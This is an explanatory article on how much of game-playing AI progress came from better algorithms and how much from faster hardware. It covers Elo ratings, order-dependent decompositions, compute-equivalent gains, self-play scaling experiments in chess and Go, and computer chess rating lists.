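# How much of game-playing AI's progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware

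## Engines, ratings and what it means to split progress

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. By 1957 Alex Bernstein had one that could play a full game on an IBM 704 mainframe. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second on specialised chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By 2009 a phone could run a strong engine. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists a tournament that year in which the program Pocket Fritz scored nine and a half points out of ten. Computers took longer to beat top professionals at Go, an older game with a larger board and far more legal moves. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

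Over those decades the machines became enormously faster and the programs became better, and people have argued for almost as long about which mattered more. Games are a good place to look for an answer because ratings put all players on one numerical scale. A fair number of old programs also still run, so a tester can hold the program fixed and change the computer, or the other way round. Estimates still differ a good deal, partly because of measurement error and partly because "the share due to software" has several meanings, which give different numbers even when everybody agrees on every rating.

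### How an engine chooses a move

Regan divides an engine into a representation of the board, an evaluation function and a search. The evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. Traditional versions add up material in hundredths of a pawn (a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500, a queen 850 to 1,000), then adjust the total for factors such as mobility, weak pawns and king safety. Programmers chose these terms by hand and, in later years, set their weights using very large numbers of test games.

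A score like this is crude, so the engine compensates by searching ahead. It goes through its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to some depth, and applies the evaluation function only to the final positions. It then works backward, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. A position gets the highest score among its successors if the engine is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. This procedure is called minimax. A ply is one move by one side, and a node is a position the engine examines during the search.

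A faster machine can search deeper, but each further ply multiplies the number of positions to examine. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten moves available at every turn, where looking four plies ahead means 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. Chess grows faster still, because its positions typically have 30 to 40 legal moves.

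Alpha-beta pruning removes a large part of the search tree without changing the answer. Suppose the engine has calculated that move A is worth 3, and has just begun on move B when it finds a reply that limits B to 2. The opponent may have an even better reply, but B is already worse than A, so the engine drops B without examining the other replies. If it tries the best move first in every position, a search to depth d with ℓ moves per position needs only about ℓ^(d/2) positions instead of ℓ^d. With 35 moves and four plies, that is 1,225 positions instead of 1.5 million.

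Much later work went into approaching that best case and then surpassing it. A shallow search gives a good order of moves for the next, deeper one. A transposition table stores the scores of positions already searched, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same position (this takes memory, which old machines had little of). Other techniques save work at the risk of error. Late-move reductions search the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. Null-move pruning gives the opponent two moves in a row, and if the opponent's position is still bad after that, the engine stops searching the line. Regan estimates that alpha-beta alone reduces the effective branching factor, the multiple by which the work grows with each ply, to about 6, and that late-move reductions can bring it below 2. At a factor of 2, a search of a billion nodes reaches about 30 plies, compared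 with 12 at a factor of 6 and not quite 6 for plain minimax. The 30-ply search is less thorough, however, because it doesn't search most of the moves to full depth.

Modern Go engines use a different method, Monte Carlo tree search. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of the method's applications, describes a cycle of four phases. The program follows promising or little-explored moves down the tree it has built so far (selection), adds new positions at the end of the path (expansion), estimates their value (evaluation), and passes that value back up to every position on the path (backpropagation). After many cycles, the tree is deeper where the play looks good than elsewhere.

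DeepMind's AlphaZero paired Monte Carlo tree search with a large neural network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network on games the program played against itself. For any position, the trained network gives a probability for each legal move, which guides the search's selection of moves, and an expected result, which replaces the handmade evaluation. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta engine, without losing any, while examining about 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. (DeepMind (2018) later gave the figures as 60 thousand and roughly 60 million.) Silver and colleagues suggest that the search suits the network because it averages over many evaluations, so the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax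 carries the largest of them to the top of the tree.

Those speeds measure different kinds of work. One AlphaZero node involves running a big network, while one Stockfish node, at the time, involved adding up some handmade terms. Nodes per move is therefore a good measure for comparing an engine with itself, but not with an engine of a different design. Compute, the number of operations a program performs, is a more general measure. Even comparisons of compute need some care when, as in this match, one engine runs on 64 ordinary processor threads and the other on four of Google's specialised neural-network chips.

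The two designs have since moved closer together. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions inside an ordinary alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network stays fast on an ordinary processor because a single move changes only part of its input, so the program needs to recompute only part of the network. Programs with learned networks also need training compute before the first game, in addition to the playing compute that goes into each move. For Stockfish 19, the 2026 release, Stockfish's developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a network from Leela, a separate engine of the AlphaZero type.

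### The rating scale

Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turn results into numbers. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, the official specification for American chess, give the expected score of a player rated d points above the opponent as

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player 200 points ahead should therefore score 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%. Testers of engines mostly use the formula backwards. When Stockfish's developers first tried NNUE against the handmade evaluation, the new version won 24,193 games out of 60,000, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. That is a score of 63.0%, and the rating difference that predicts 63.0% is 93 points.

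Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to every engine in a list would leave every prediction unchanged. Each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. Going from 2400 to 2800 and going from 3200 to 3600 are equal steps by definition, whether or not they took similar effort.

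The Elo formula fits results between real engines fairly well, but not exactly. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked it on nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900 and found that the stronger engine tends to score higher than its rating lead predicts. Among human players, Berg found that the weaker player does better than predicted. The rating gap between two engines can therefore look larger in a direct match than in a list where both have played many others, and adding up the gaps from matches between successive versions of one engine may overstate its total improvement.

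Another problem is that draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared with Go, as Silver and colleagues remark. In Berg's data, equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with the highest proportions among the top-rated engines. Regan argues that draws also put a ceiling on ratings. An engine that can draw half its games against any opponent scores at least 25%, so by the Elo formula no opponent can be rated more than 191 points above it. If chess engines are near such a limit, a late improvement in software or hardware will add fewer points than the same improvement would have added earlier.

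### Four ratings and two orders

With a rating scale, the obvious way to split progress between algorithms and hardware is to rate an old program and a new one, each on an old machine and a new one. Here are some invented ratings for the four combinations.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 2400 | 2700 |
| **New program** | 2900 | 3500 |

History went from the top left corner to the bottom right, a gain of 1,100 points. How much of it was software?

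Software's share of the progress depends on whether the program or the machine changes first. The old program on the old machine is rated 2400. If the program changes first, the rating rises to 2900, and the new machine then adds 600 points to reach 3500. Software accounts for 500 of the 1,100 points gained, or 45%. If the machine changes first, the rating rises to 2700, and the new program adds the remaining 800 points, so software's share is 73%. The same four ratings therefore support both the claim that most of the progress came from hardware and the claim that nearly three quarters came from software.

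The spread has a single cause. On its own, the new program is worth 500 points, and on its own the new machine is worth 300. If the two simply added up, the new pair would stand at 3200. It stands at 3500, and the extra 300 points appear only when the new program and the new machine come together. This is the interaction:

3500 − 2900 − 2700 + 2400 = 300.

The factor counted second gets credit for the whole interaction. Reversing the order therefore moves 300 of the 1,100 points, or 27 percentage points, from one factor to the other, which accounts for the full difference between 45% and 73%.

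Alpha-beta pruning is one real mechanism that produces such an interaction. With 35 moves per position, on a machine that can search 1.5 million positions, an old program using plain minimax searches 4 plies ahead and a new one using ideal alpha-beta searches 8. On a machine 1,225 times faster, minimax reaches 6 plies and alpha-beta reaches 12. Alpha-beta therefore adds 4 plies on the slow machine and 6 on the fast one, with no change to the code. The interaction can also be negative. If drawishness had held the new pair in the table down to 3000, the interaction would be −200, and software would get 83% of the gain when counted first and 50% when counted second, reversing the order effect.

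The usual remedy is to average the results from both orders, which gives software (500 + 800)/2 = 650 points, or 59%, and hardware 450. Economists and statisticians call the general version, an average over all possible orders, the Shapley value. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend it for cases like this one, where inputs combine nonlinearly and the answer depends on which one the analyst removes first. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used it in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* to divide gains in image classification, and their estimates of the share due to growing compute were mostly between 30% and 55%.

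Averaging makes sense because real programs and machines improved side by side, in small steps. If they advance in lockstep in the invented example, and the interaction builds up evenly, then crediting each small step to its own cause also gives software 650 points. But the resulting 59% describes only how history went. If the machines had stood still, programmers would have gained 500 points, as the old machine's column shows. Today's players would lose 800 points if they ran yesterday's program on today's machine.

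In practice people often mix the orders without noticing. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, offered prizes for experiments on the question. A commenter, hippke, proposed filling in such a table with a 1997 engine and PC and a 2021 engine and PC. Before any test, hippke guessed that software accounted for 70% of the progress, because Stockfish had gained about 700 points in eight years at constant compute, while a 400-fold growth in compute had added about 375. This calculation measures the software gain on recent machines, so it counts software second and credits it with any interaction. The hardware figure also looks too low. In the same comment, hippke put the gain from doubling compute at about 70 points, and 400-fold is 8.6 doublings, which would add some 600 points and cut software's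 share to 54%. Another commenter objected that the 700 points came from matches between versions of Stockfish, which tend to exaggerate gains. The 70% figure may still be right, but it depends heavily on choices made before any game is played.

### Points or multiples of compute

A share of Elo is one way to express what software contributed. The alternative is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an old program's compute must rise before it matches a new program. The Stockfish developers used both kinds of measure when they announced version 17. It was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 16, and somebody upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. (The baselines differ, so 46 points and a factor of six are not two descriptions of one improvement.)

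Converting one measure to the other requires a third number, the Elo per doubling, which is the rating an unchanged program gains when its compute doubles. Rating rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Thompson and colleagues found that chess and Go programs needed exponential growth in computing power for linear gains in rating.

Go back to the invented table and suppose that the new machine is 1,024 times faster than the old one, which is ten doublings. The old program gained 300 points from it, or 30 per doubling. The new program gained 600, or 60 per doubling. If those rates hold throughout, the compute-equivalent gain of the new program depends on the level of play at which one measures it:

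| Level of play | Compute the old program needs, relative to the new one |
|---|---|
| 2400 | about 320 times |
| 2900 | about 100,000 times |
| 3500 | about 100 million times |

The new program could lose 500 points and still play at the 2400 level. At 60 points per doubling of compute, that loss corresponds to halving its compute 8.3 times. The old program, even on the new machine, is 800 points short of the 3500 level. At 30 points per doubling, it would need 26.7 more doublings to get there.

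The Elo shares for these two comparisons are the 45% and 73% given earlier, while the compute-equivalent gains are 320 and 100 million. The two measures agree when the gains are counted in doublings. Software was worth 8.3 doublings and hardware 10 in the first comparison, which gives software 45% of the total. In the second, software was worth 26.7 doublings and hardware again 10, which gives software 73%. The Elo share is based on the number of doublings, and the compute-equivalent gain is 2 raised to that number. At the higher level, a split of about three to one therefore corresponds to a software factor about 100,000 times the size of the hardware factor.

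The disagreement gets worse where returns diminish. A program improvement of 210 Elo points equals an eightfold increase in compute if each doubling adds 70 points, but a 128-fold increase if each doubling adds only 30. As returns diminish, the compute-equivalent gain can therefore keep growing while the improvement in Elo stays the same. If the old program stops improving before it reaches the new one's level, no finite factor exists. Another commenter on Christiano's post gave what may be an example from Go. KataGo, an open-source engine with a neural network, reaches a strong amateur grade on a single processor core with one simulation per move, and according to the commenter, older engines cannot reach that grade even on large clusters.

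Elo is the natural unit for measuring playing strength, but the factor is more useful for measuring efficiency, because if a program can do the same work with a hundredth of the compute, its owner can run a hundred copies on the same machines. A factor is only meaningful together with the level of play at which it was measured.

### Software that fits bigger computers

Christiano separates three sources of progress in chess engines: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to the bigger computers. Most accounts use only the first two categories and include the gains from adaptation in whichever they count second.

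The history of board representation shows how software adapts to hardware. Programmers had discussed bitboards since the late 1950s. A bitboard stores the squares that a type of piece occupies as a string of 64 ones and zeros, one for each square of the board. According to Regan, 64-bit processors, which handle such a string as a single number, decided the matter in favour of bitboards, and later processors even had an instruction for counting the ones. The idea and the code are software, but the idea was around for decades before hardware made it effective. The gain in speed can't be credited to either alone, because it largely disappears if you remove the new code or the new processor. The same is true of an evaluation term that is too slow to be worth using on an old machine but fast on a new one. It is also true to some degree of NNUE, whose advantage over the handmade evaluation "depends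 somewhat on the hardware", as Stockfish's developers put it when they introduced it.

To measure the third factor, Christiano proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on a machine from its own time, and the tester cuts the new engine's compute until it barely wins. This measures absolute improvement at the task the old engine was built for. In the second, the new engine runs on a machine from its own time, and the tester raises the old engine's compute until the old engine wins. This measures absolute improvement and adaptation together. In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old hardware, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to win the second. Absolute improvement would then be a hundredfold gain, and adaptation would account for the remaining factor of 100 in the second match. Typical measures of software progress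 fall somewhere between the two results, depending on the machine used for the comparison.

Subtracting one match result from the other does not fully isolate the effect of deliberate tuning. As the alpha-beta example showed, an idea can help more on a bigger machine even if nobody adapted it. The second number also rises when the old engine's returns from extra hardware diminish. The difference between the matches is better read as the gain from everything that helps only at scale than as a measure of deliberate tuning. This may not matter much for forecasting, since neither kind of gain is available without the bigger machine.

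The first match can be biased in either direction. Few people still try to write the best possible program for a 1995 computer, so a modern engine on that computer may understate what decades of effort at that scale would have produced. Christiano therefore wanted the tester to use whichever modern engine works best on tiny machines. In the other direction, a modern engine contains the products of large computers, such as opening books, endgame tables and learned weights like the Stockfish 19 network. A rerun, meaning a test that plays programs of different years on chosen amounts of compute, can limit programs to the old machine's speed and memory and still let in knowledge that no old machine could have generated. Christiano asked testers to exclude such knowledge where producing it took more compute than the old engine's makers could have afforded, or at least to measure its influence.

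The same difficulty arises when people try to reduce algorithmic progress (better play from the same compute, or equal play from less) to a single rate. Economic models of AI often multiply physical compute by an efficiency factor and call the product effective compute. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation built this way, acknowledges that this concept cannot capture algorithms that do better at some scales than at others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that, under its extrapolations, most of the efficiency gains in language models depend on scale and the measured rate of progress changes with the choice of reference algorithm.

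Forecasters care about the split because AI systems might take over the work of improving AI software and do it so fast that the stock of computers has no time to grow. Progress would then depend on what software can deliver without new hardware. For this reason, Christiano singled out better software, the first of the three factors, as the one to know when extrapolating to very large investments in software research. One commenter doubted that chess could tell anyone much about AI in general, because choosing a field with a long, steady record selects against sudden breakthroughs. Another thought the experiment would forecast little unless it dealt with neural networks. Christiano replied only that if performance responds to research effort in much the same way in a few different domains, that is some evidence that neural networks will behave similarly. Even then, the forecast depends heavily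 on which number is carried over. In the invented example, programmers confined to the old machine would have gained 500 points and a 320-fold improvement in efficiency at the old level of play. A forecaster who used the new machine's column would instead predict that they would gain 800 points, or a factor of 100 million.

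## What extra computing power buys an unchanged program

The simplest test of hardware is to have a program play a copy of itself that gets more time or a deeper search. Both sides run the same code, so any lasting difference in the score comes from the extra search.

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson tested the effect of deeper search by playing copies of Belle, a chess machine that later became computer world champion, against each other. In his first experiment, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other in matches of twenty games, at depths from 3 to 8 plies. The three-ply copy scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply copy, which scored 5½ against the five-ply copy. In a second experiment, copies searching 4 to 9 plies all played each other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain per ply as 246 rating points in the first experiment and 217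 in the second. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports a gain of about 200 points per ply between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. The best programs of 1980 were rated around 2000.

Monty Newborn had meanwhile compared the number of nodes that various programs searched in three minutes with their tournament results, and suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. This agrees with Thompson's first result if each further ply multiplies the work by 5.5, because a ply then takes 2.46 doublings, or 246 points. With 200 points per ply and a factor of six, which Levy and Newborn used later, a doubling adds only 77 points. Levy and Newborn also tried to confirm the 200-point figure by showing that the best programs had gained about that much for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace objects that this would leave roughly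 no software progress over that period. Unlike historical comparisons, experiments with a fixed program can separate the effect of hardware from that of software.

Thompson's matches were very short, though. Heinz calculates the standard error of a score w over n games as √(w(1 − w)/n). A 15–5 win corresponds to 191 points, but its 95% range runs from about 40 to almost 480. Heinz reviewed the published self-play experiments in chess, including Belle's, and concluded that none could measure the gain per step with any confidence. One program, Zugzwang, had gained 109 points per doubling over nine doublings with no sign of a decline, and another, The Turk, had seemed to gain more at greater depths. Heinz estimated that a test for diminishing returns needs at least 1,000 games per match.

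Heinz then ran such a test with Fritz 6, a strong commercial engine, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The copies played each opening twice with colours reversed. *Self-play* (Haworth, 2002) gives the results after Heinz extended every match to 3,000 games. Going from 5 to 6 plies added 159 points, and each further ply up to 12 added 169, 137, 134, 115, 92 and 84 in turn. The deeper copy's wins fell from 56% to 35% of games and draws rose from 30.5% to 53%, while its losses stayed near 11%.

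Heinz had claimed 95% confidence that returns diminish, but Haworth found that the evidence was stronger. Heinz's formula treats two draws as a win and a loss, which overstates the variance. If a share d of the games are drawn and the average score is s, the variance of one game's result is s(1 − s) − d/4, not s(1 − s). In the 12-ply match, this correction reduces the standard error from 0.9 to 0.6 percentage points. With it, and a better treatment of independent matches, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident that the deeper copy's score declines from 6 to 8 to 10 to 12 plies, and likewise from 7 to 9 to 11. The scores of some neighbouring matches remain hard to distinguish. Nobody has explained why the seventh ply apparently helped more than the sixth.

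### Doubling nodes and time

A ply is an awkward unit for measuring hardware gains because the work needed to search one ply deeper varies. Belle needed about six times the work, whereas the engine in the forum thread *Elo Increase per Doubling* gained a little more than a ply from each doubling of nodes. Later testers therefore mostly doubled nodes or thinking time. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos did this with Houdini 3, then among the strongest engines. Each row of the table shows a match between two copies of the engine, with results given for the copy that had twice the nodes.

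| Nodes per move | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 4,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 |
| 4,000 → 8,000 | 74% | 18% | 7% | 280 |
| 8,000 → 16,000 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 237 |
| 16,000 → 32,000 | 63% | 27% | 9% | 208 |
| 32,000 → 64,000 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 179 |
| 64,000 → 128,000 | 52% | 38% | 10% | 156 |
| 128,000 → 256,000 | 47% | 43% | 10% | 136 |
| 256,000 → 512,000 | 45% | 47% | 8% | 134 |
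| 512,000 → 1 million | 40% | 51% | 8% | 115 |
| 1 → 2 million | 34% | 57% | 8% | 93 |
| 2 → 4 million | 31% | 61% | 9% | 79 |
| 4 → 8 million | 29% | 64% | 7% | 78 |

The first six matches had about 5,000 games each and the last three about 1,000 each, so the bottom row has an error of about 13 points either way. Laskos summarized the results in a rule of thumb that a doubling adds about 18,100/(ln N)² points, where N is the number of nodes per move. The rule fits well if N is the slower copy's count, giving 313 points for the first row and 78 for the last.

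Extrapolating the ladder is much less reliable. Laskos added up the gains from a different fitted curve over endless doublings and estimated that perfect play would rate about 4,870 on the CCRL, a large rating list for engines. Another forum member added up the gains from the rule of thumb and got about 4,540 to 4,590, depending on how one reads N. In a later thread, *Doubling of time control*, Laskos estimated that the engine Komodo would stop gaining at 3,700 to 3,800, then withdrew some of the more general claims about such limits.

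Komodo's measured gains follow the same pattern. In *Doubling of time control*, fastgm played 3,000 games with Komodo 9.3 for each doubling of time. Eight successive doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points.

A ladder for Stockfish 8 looks rather different. The commenter hippke, who had proposed the table of old and new engines on old and new PCs, published this ladder in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). The baseline was a CCRL rating of 3302 on an old Athlon processor, at about 17.5 million nodes per move. A machine ten times as fast can search that many nodes per move in 90 seconds for 40 moves. When hippke played this version against one with 45 seconds, the difference was only 14 points. The next three halvings lowered the rating by 20, 28 and 35 points. Further halvings brought larger but erratic losses of 108, 67, 53, 175, 86, 277, 201 and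 finally 335 points, for the step from 8,500 nodes per move to 4,300.

The 14 points come from 100 games, for which Heinz's formula gives a 95% range of −55 to +84. Even if 60 of the games were draws, Haworth's correction narrows the range only to −29 to +58. Better measurements suggest that hippke's gains for the top steps are too small. *Useful data*, a collection of tests by Stockfish's developers, includes a 1,000-game match in which one copy had 480 seconds and the other 60, plus a small increment per move. The copy with more time gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling. At a million nodes a second, the match covers much the same range as hippke's top three steps, which add up to 62 points. Laskos, discussing another test in the thread *Stockfish 8*, estimated that doubling the time was worth about 90 points in that test.

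Memory may be part of the difference, since hippke's experiment limited it. The developers measured how much weaker Stockfish 15.1 plays when its transposition table, which stores positions it has already searched, is too small. With a one-megabyte table, it was 48 points weaker than with ample memory in 60-second games and 95 points weaker in games four times as long. A longer search has more to store, so quadrupling the time without enlarging the table misses nearly 50 points of the gain. Newer computers normally have more memory as well as more speed, so tests that vary only time can understate how much they improve a program's play.

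### The same experiment in Go

Changing the number of playouts per move is a convenient way to vary how much computing a Monte Carlo Go program does. A playout is a simulated game from the current position to the end, which the program uses to estimate how good a move is. *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012) describes one of the strongest open-source Go programs of the time and reports its rating against another program as the number of playouts grew. Grace reprints the curve. Each doubling of playouts raised the rating by less than the one before, and clusters of machines without fast shared memory gained less than a single machine did from the same number of playouts.

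A 2008 study tested MoGo, then a top Go program, and FatMan, a much weaker one. It gave MoGo 64 playouts per move and FatMan 1,024 so that they would start at similar strength, then doubled both numbers at each level of the test. Grace estimates that each doubling added about 100 points, again with diminishing returns, and that in the middle of the range a Go program beats a copy with half its compute about 65% of the time.

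ELF OpenGo (2019), Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, was much stronger than MoGo but gained more per doubling. Doubling the search still added about 200 points to its final network. If the gain depended only on how well a program already played, ELF OpenGo should have gained less. Its developers took the result as a sign that the network's capacity was limiting the program's strength, leaving extra search many weaknesses to compensate for.

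### Why the gain shrinks

Part of the explanation is that the search tree grows exponentially with depth, so each doubling of compute adds a roughly constant amount of depth. *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?* points out that this is a reason to expect strength to rise with the logarithm of compute, although experiments have given mixed results. But the gain per doubling shrinks only if later plies add less strength than earlier ones, as they did for Fritz.

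Extra plies gain less at greater depth, even though they keep changing the engine's choice of move. Heinz describes an experiment in which Hyatt and Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies. From the ninth ply on, each ply changed the preferred move in 15% to 17% of positions, and the rate hardly declined. Presumably more and more of these changes swap one adequate move for another. An extra ply wins points only if it avoids a mistake that matters, and a deep search leaves fewer of those.

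Some invented numbers show how this interacts with draws. Suppose that a game without serious mistakes is a draw, that mistakes by both sides cancel, and that every doubling halves the share of games in which a program makes one. If the slower copy errs in 40% of games and the faster in 20%, the faster copy wins 32% and loses 12%. It scores 60%, a lead of 70 points. Several doublings later the rates are 4% and 2%. The faster copy now scores 51%, a lead of 7 points, although it still makes half as many mistakes as its opponent. (In the real matches the faster copy's losses stayed about level instead of falling, so the model is too simple. Haworth lists the steady loss rate among the open questions.)

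The effect of draws on the Elo scale accounts for most of the later decline in gains, but the early decline is real, since it also appears when draws are set aside. In the first row of the Houdini table, the faster copy won eleven games for every one it lost. By the sixth row the ratio was about five to one. After that it fell only slightly, to around four to one in the last three rows, while the Elo gain halved from 156 to 78.

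The Stockfish developers' data allow a better test. They gave Stockfish 17 a fixed amount of time and repeatedly doubled the time for its opponent, Stockfish 14, so the drop in Stockfish 17's lead measures how much each doubling helped Stockfish 14. They used two sets of openings, an ordinary one and one that gives one side a clear advantage, which reduces draws. Besides Elo, they used a measure based on pairs of games, in which the engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed. It is the logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, ignoring pairs that end level and counting 2–0 pairs double.

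| Openings | Stockfish 14's time | Elo gained | Gain on the pair measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 → 80 seconds | 26 | 61 |
| Ordinary | 240 → 480 seconds | 12 | 53 |
| Unbalanced | 40 → 80 seconds | 59 | 57 |
| Unbalanced | 240 → 480 seconds | 42 | 48 |

Doubling the time from 240 to 480 seconds was worth either 12 or 42 Elo points for the same engine against the same opponent, depending on the openings. The pair measure hardly depends on the openings. With ordinary openings, the Elo gain fell by more than half between the shorter and the longer games, but the pair measure fell by only about a seventh, so most of the decline in the Elo gain was an effect of the Elo scale. This problem is severe at this level because, according to Stockfish's developers, top engines playing balanced openings now draw nearly all their games. In their example, an engine that wins 19 games, loses 2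 and draws 79 has won convincingly, but its lead is only 60 Elo points.

Returns decline in Go as well as in chess, and draws can't explain the decline in Go because half a point in the scoring normally rules them out. The decline also appears when strength is measured in dan, the steps of the Go ranking system, instead of Elo. *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, a forum thread, reports that doubling the time for the program Crazy Stone added 0.87 of a dan at the level of 3 dan and 0.63 at 6 dan. The size of the returns varies a good deal between engines, as MoGo and ELF OpenGo show, and between versions of one engine. In games of a few seconds with unbalanced openings, 20% more time added 38 Elo points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15.

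### Why copies of one program exaggerate

Another weakness of the ladders is that nearly all of these matches are between closely related programs. Two copies of a program use the same evaluation function, so they make the same errors in the same positions, and those errors mostly cancel. The remaining difference is in tactics that only the faster copy searches deeply enough to find, and these nearly always favour it. Games against an unrelated engine also depend on many other things, such as differences in how the two engines score a pawn structure, and an extra ply often doesn't help with those. The same extra depth therefore tends to produce a larger lead over a copy than over a varied field.

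Rating lists give a rough measure of this effect. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has rated chess programs since the 1980s, moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by an average of 120 points. Grace subtracts the probable effects of the extra cores and the new operating system, which leaves 0 to 30 points for the doubled speed. That is far below the roughly 70 points found in most self-play tests. However, the subtraction is rough, and Grace also quotes a forum estimate of 60.

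If self-play exaggerates every step of a ladder by a similar proportion, it inflates the total but doesn't cause the decline from one step to the next. The twelve steps of the Houdini ladder add up to 1,998 points, but Laskos never played the fastest copy against the slowest, and the gap between them might be considerably smaller if both were rated against other engines.

### Pricing ten doublings

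People who want to know how much of chess progress came from hardware often count the doublings in computer speed and multiply by a fixed number of points. A common choice is 70. Ten doublings are then worth 700 points wherever they begin. The Houdini ladder gives quite different prices:

| Nodes per move | At a flat 70 | On the Houdini ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 2 million | 700 | 1,841 |
| 8,000 → 8 million | 700 | 1,415 |
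| 8 million → 8 billion | 700 | about 520 |

The last figure comes from the rule of thumb, since Laskos's matches stopped at 8 million nodes. The flat rate of 70 points per doubling underestimates the early doublings by more than half and overestimates the late ones. A better constant would not help, because the right value keeps falling as computers get faster, and a slope fitted to the whole history of chess averages over that decline. Newborn's figure in the 1970s was 100 points. *The New Chess World Champion*, written almost 18 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, gives the usual estimate as 50 points a decade earlier and closer to 30 by then. When a tester moved Stockfish 18 from one processor core to two in March 2026, the program gained only 12 points, and more than nine games in ten were draws.

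The choice can change which period of hardware progress looks more important. hippke collected speeds for Stockfish 8 on home computers: about 1,000 nodes a second on a 386 from 1989, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999 and 71 million on an AMD processor from 2021. Speed doubled 7 times in the first interval and about 9 times in the second. At a flat 70 points per doubling, faster hardware added 490 points in the first interval and 640 in the second. With 22.5 seconds per move, the Houdini ladder and its rule of thumb give about 960 points for the first interval and 550 for the second. These numbers are rough because they apply one engine's ladder to another engine's speeds, and hippke warns that the speeds assigned to old machines may be off by a factor of a few. A program written in 1989 would also have had its own ladder, and measurements on Houdini and Stockfish don't show how steep it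 was.

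## Rating lists and regressions over the whole history

Speed experiments measure how much one program gains from extra compute. To estimate how much progress came from better software, you also need to know how much the best programs improved in total and which machines they ran on. The main record of both is a set of rating lists that volunteers have kept since the 1980s.

### How the lists work

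The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, from its Swedish initials) runs the longest-running list. Johan Enroth helped to found its forerunner in 1979, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page. Its members first rated dedicated chess computers with built-in programs and later moved on to PCs. Their games are slow, with two hours per side for the first 40 moves and another hour for the next 20, according to the notes to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019). Engines usually use their own opening books (stores of prepared first moves), and many keep calculating during the opponent's turn.

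SSDF rates combinations of program and machine, so one program can have several ratings. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), the engine Arasan 23.4 has 3439 points on a four-core Intel Q6600 and 3524 on an eight-core AMD Ryzen. An earlier version, Arasan 21.2, was 202 points weaker than 23.4 on the Q6600. Upgrading first the program and then the machine therefore adds 202 points for software and 85 for hardware, a split of about 70% to 30%. To reverse the order, you would need a rating for Arasan 21.2 on the Ryzen. (The Ryzen figure for the new version is also shaky, because it comes from only 160 games.)

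Two newer lists, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), keep the hardware constant for years at a time. Heinz van Kempen started CEGT. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* page dates both lists to 2005.

CCRL's testers own different computers, so they adjust the time limit to compensate. CCRL originally allowed 40 minutes for 40 moves on a 2.4 GHz Athlon 64. Each tester timed a fixed task in the engine Crafty, which took 48 seconds on the reference machine. A tester whose computer took 55 seconds gave the engines about 46 minutes (40 × 55/48). The present standard is 15 minutes for 40 moves on an Intel i7-4770K, with Stockfish 10 as the benchmark. If the i7 runs engines about 2.7 times as fast as the Athlon did, the work per move has stayed the same. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, still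 gave this standard in the week Stockfish 19 entered testing.

CCRL's testers choose which engines play each other. They normally run 30 games per pair and try to avoid pairing engines more than about 400 rating points apart. They turn off learning between games and thinking on the opponent's time, and replace the engines' own opening books with neutral ones of at most 12 moves. A CCRL rating therefore describes an engine's search and evaluation, unlike an SSDF rating, which covers the whole package a customer would buy.

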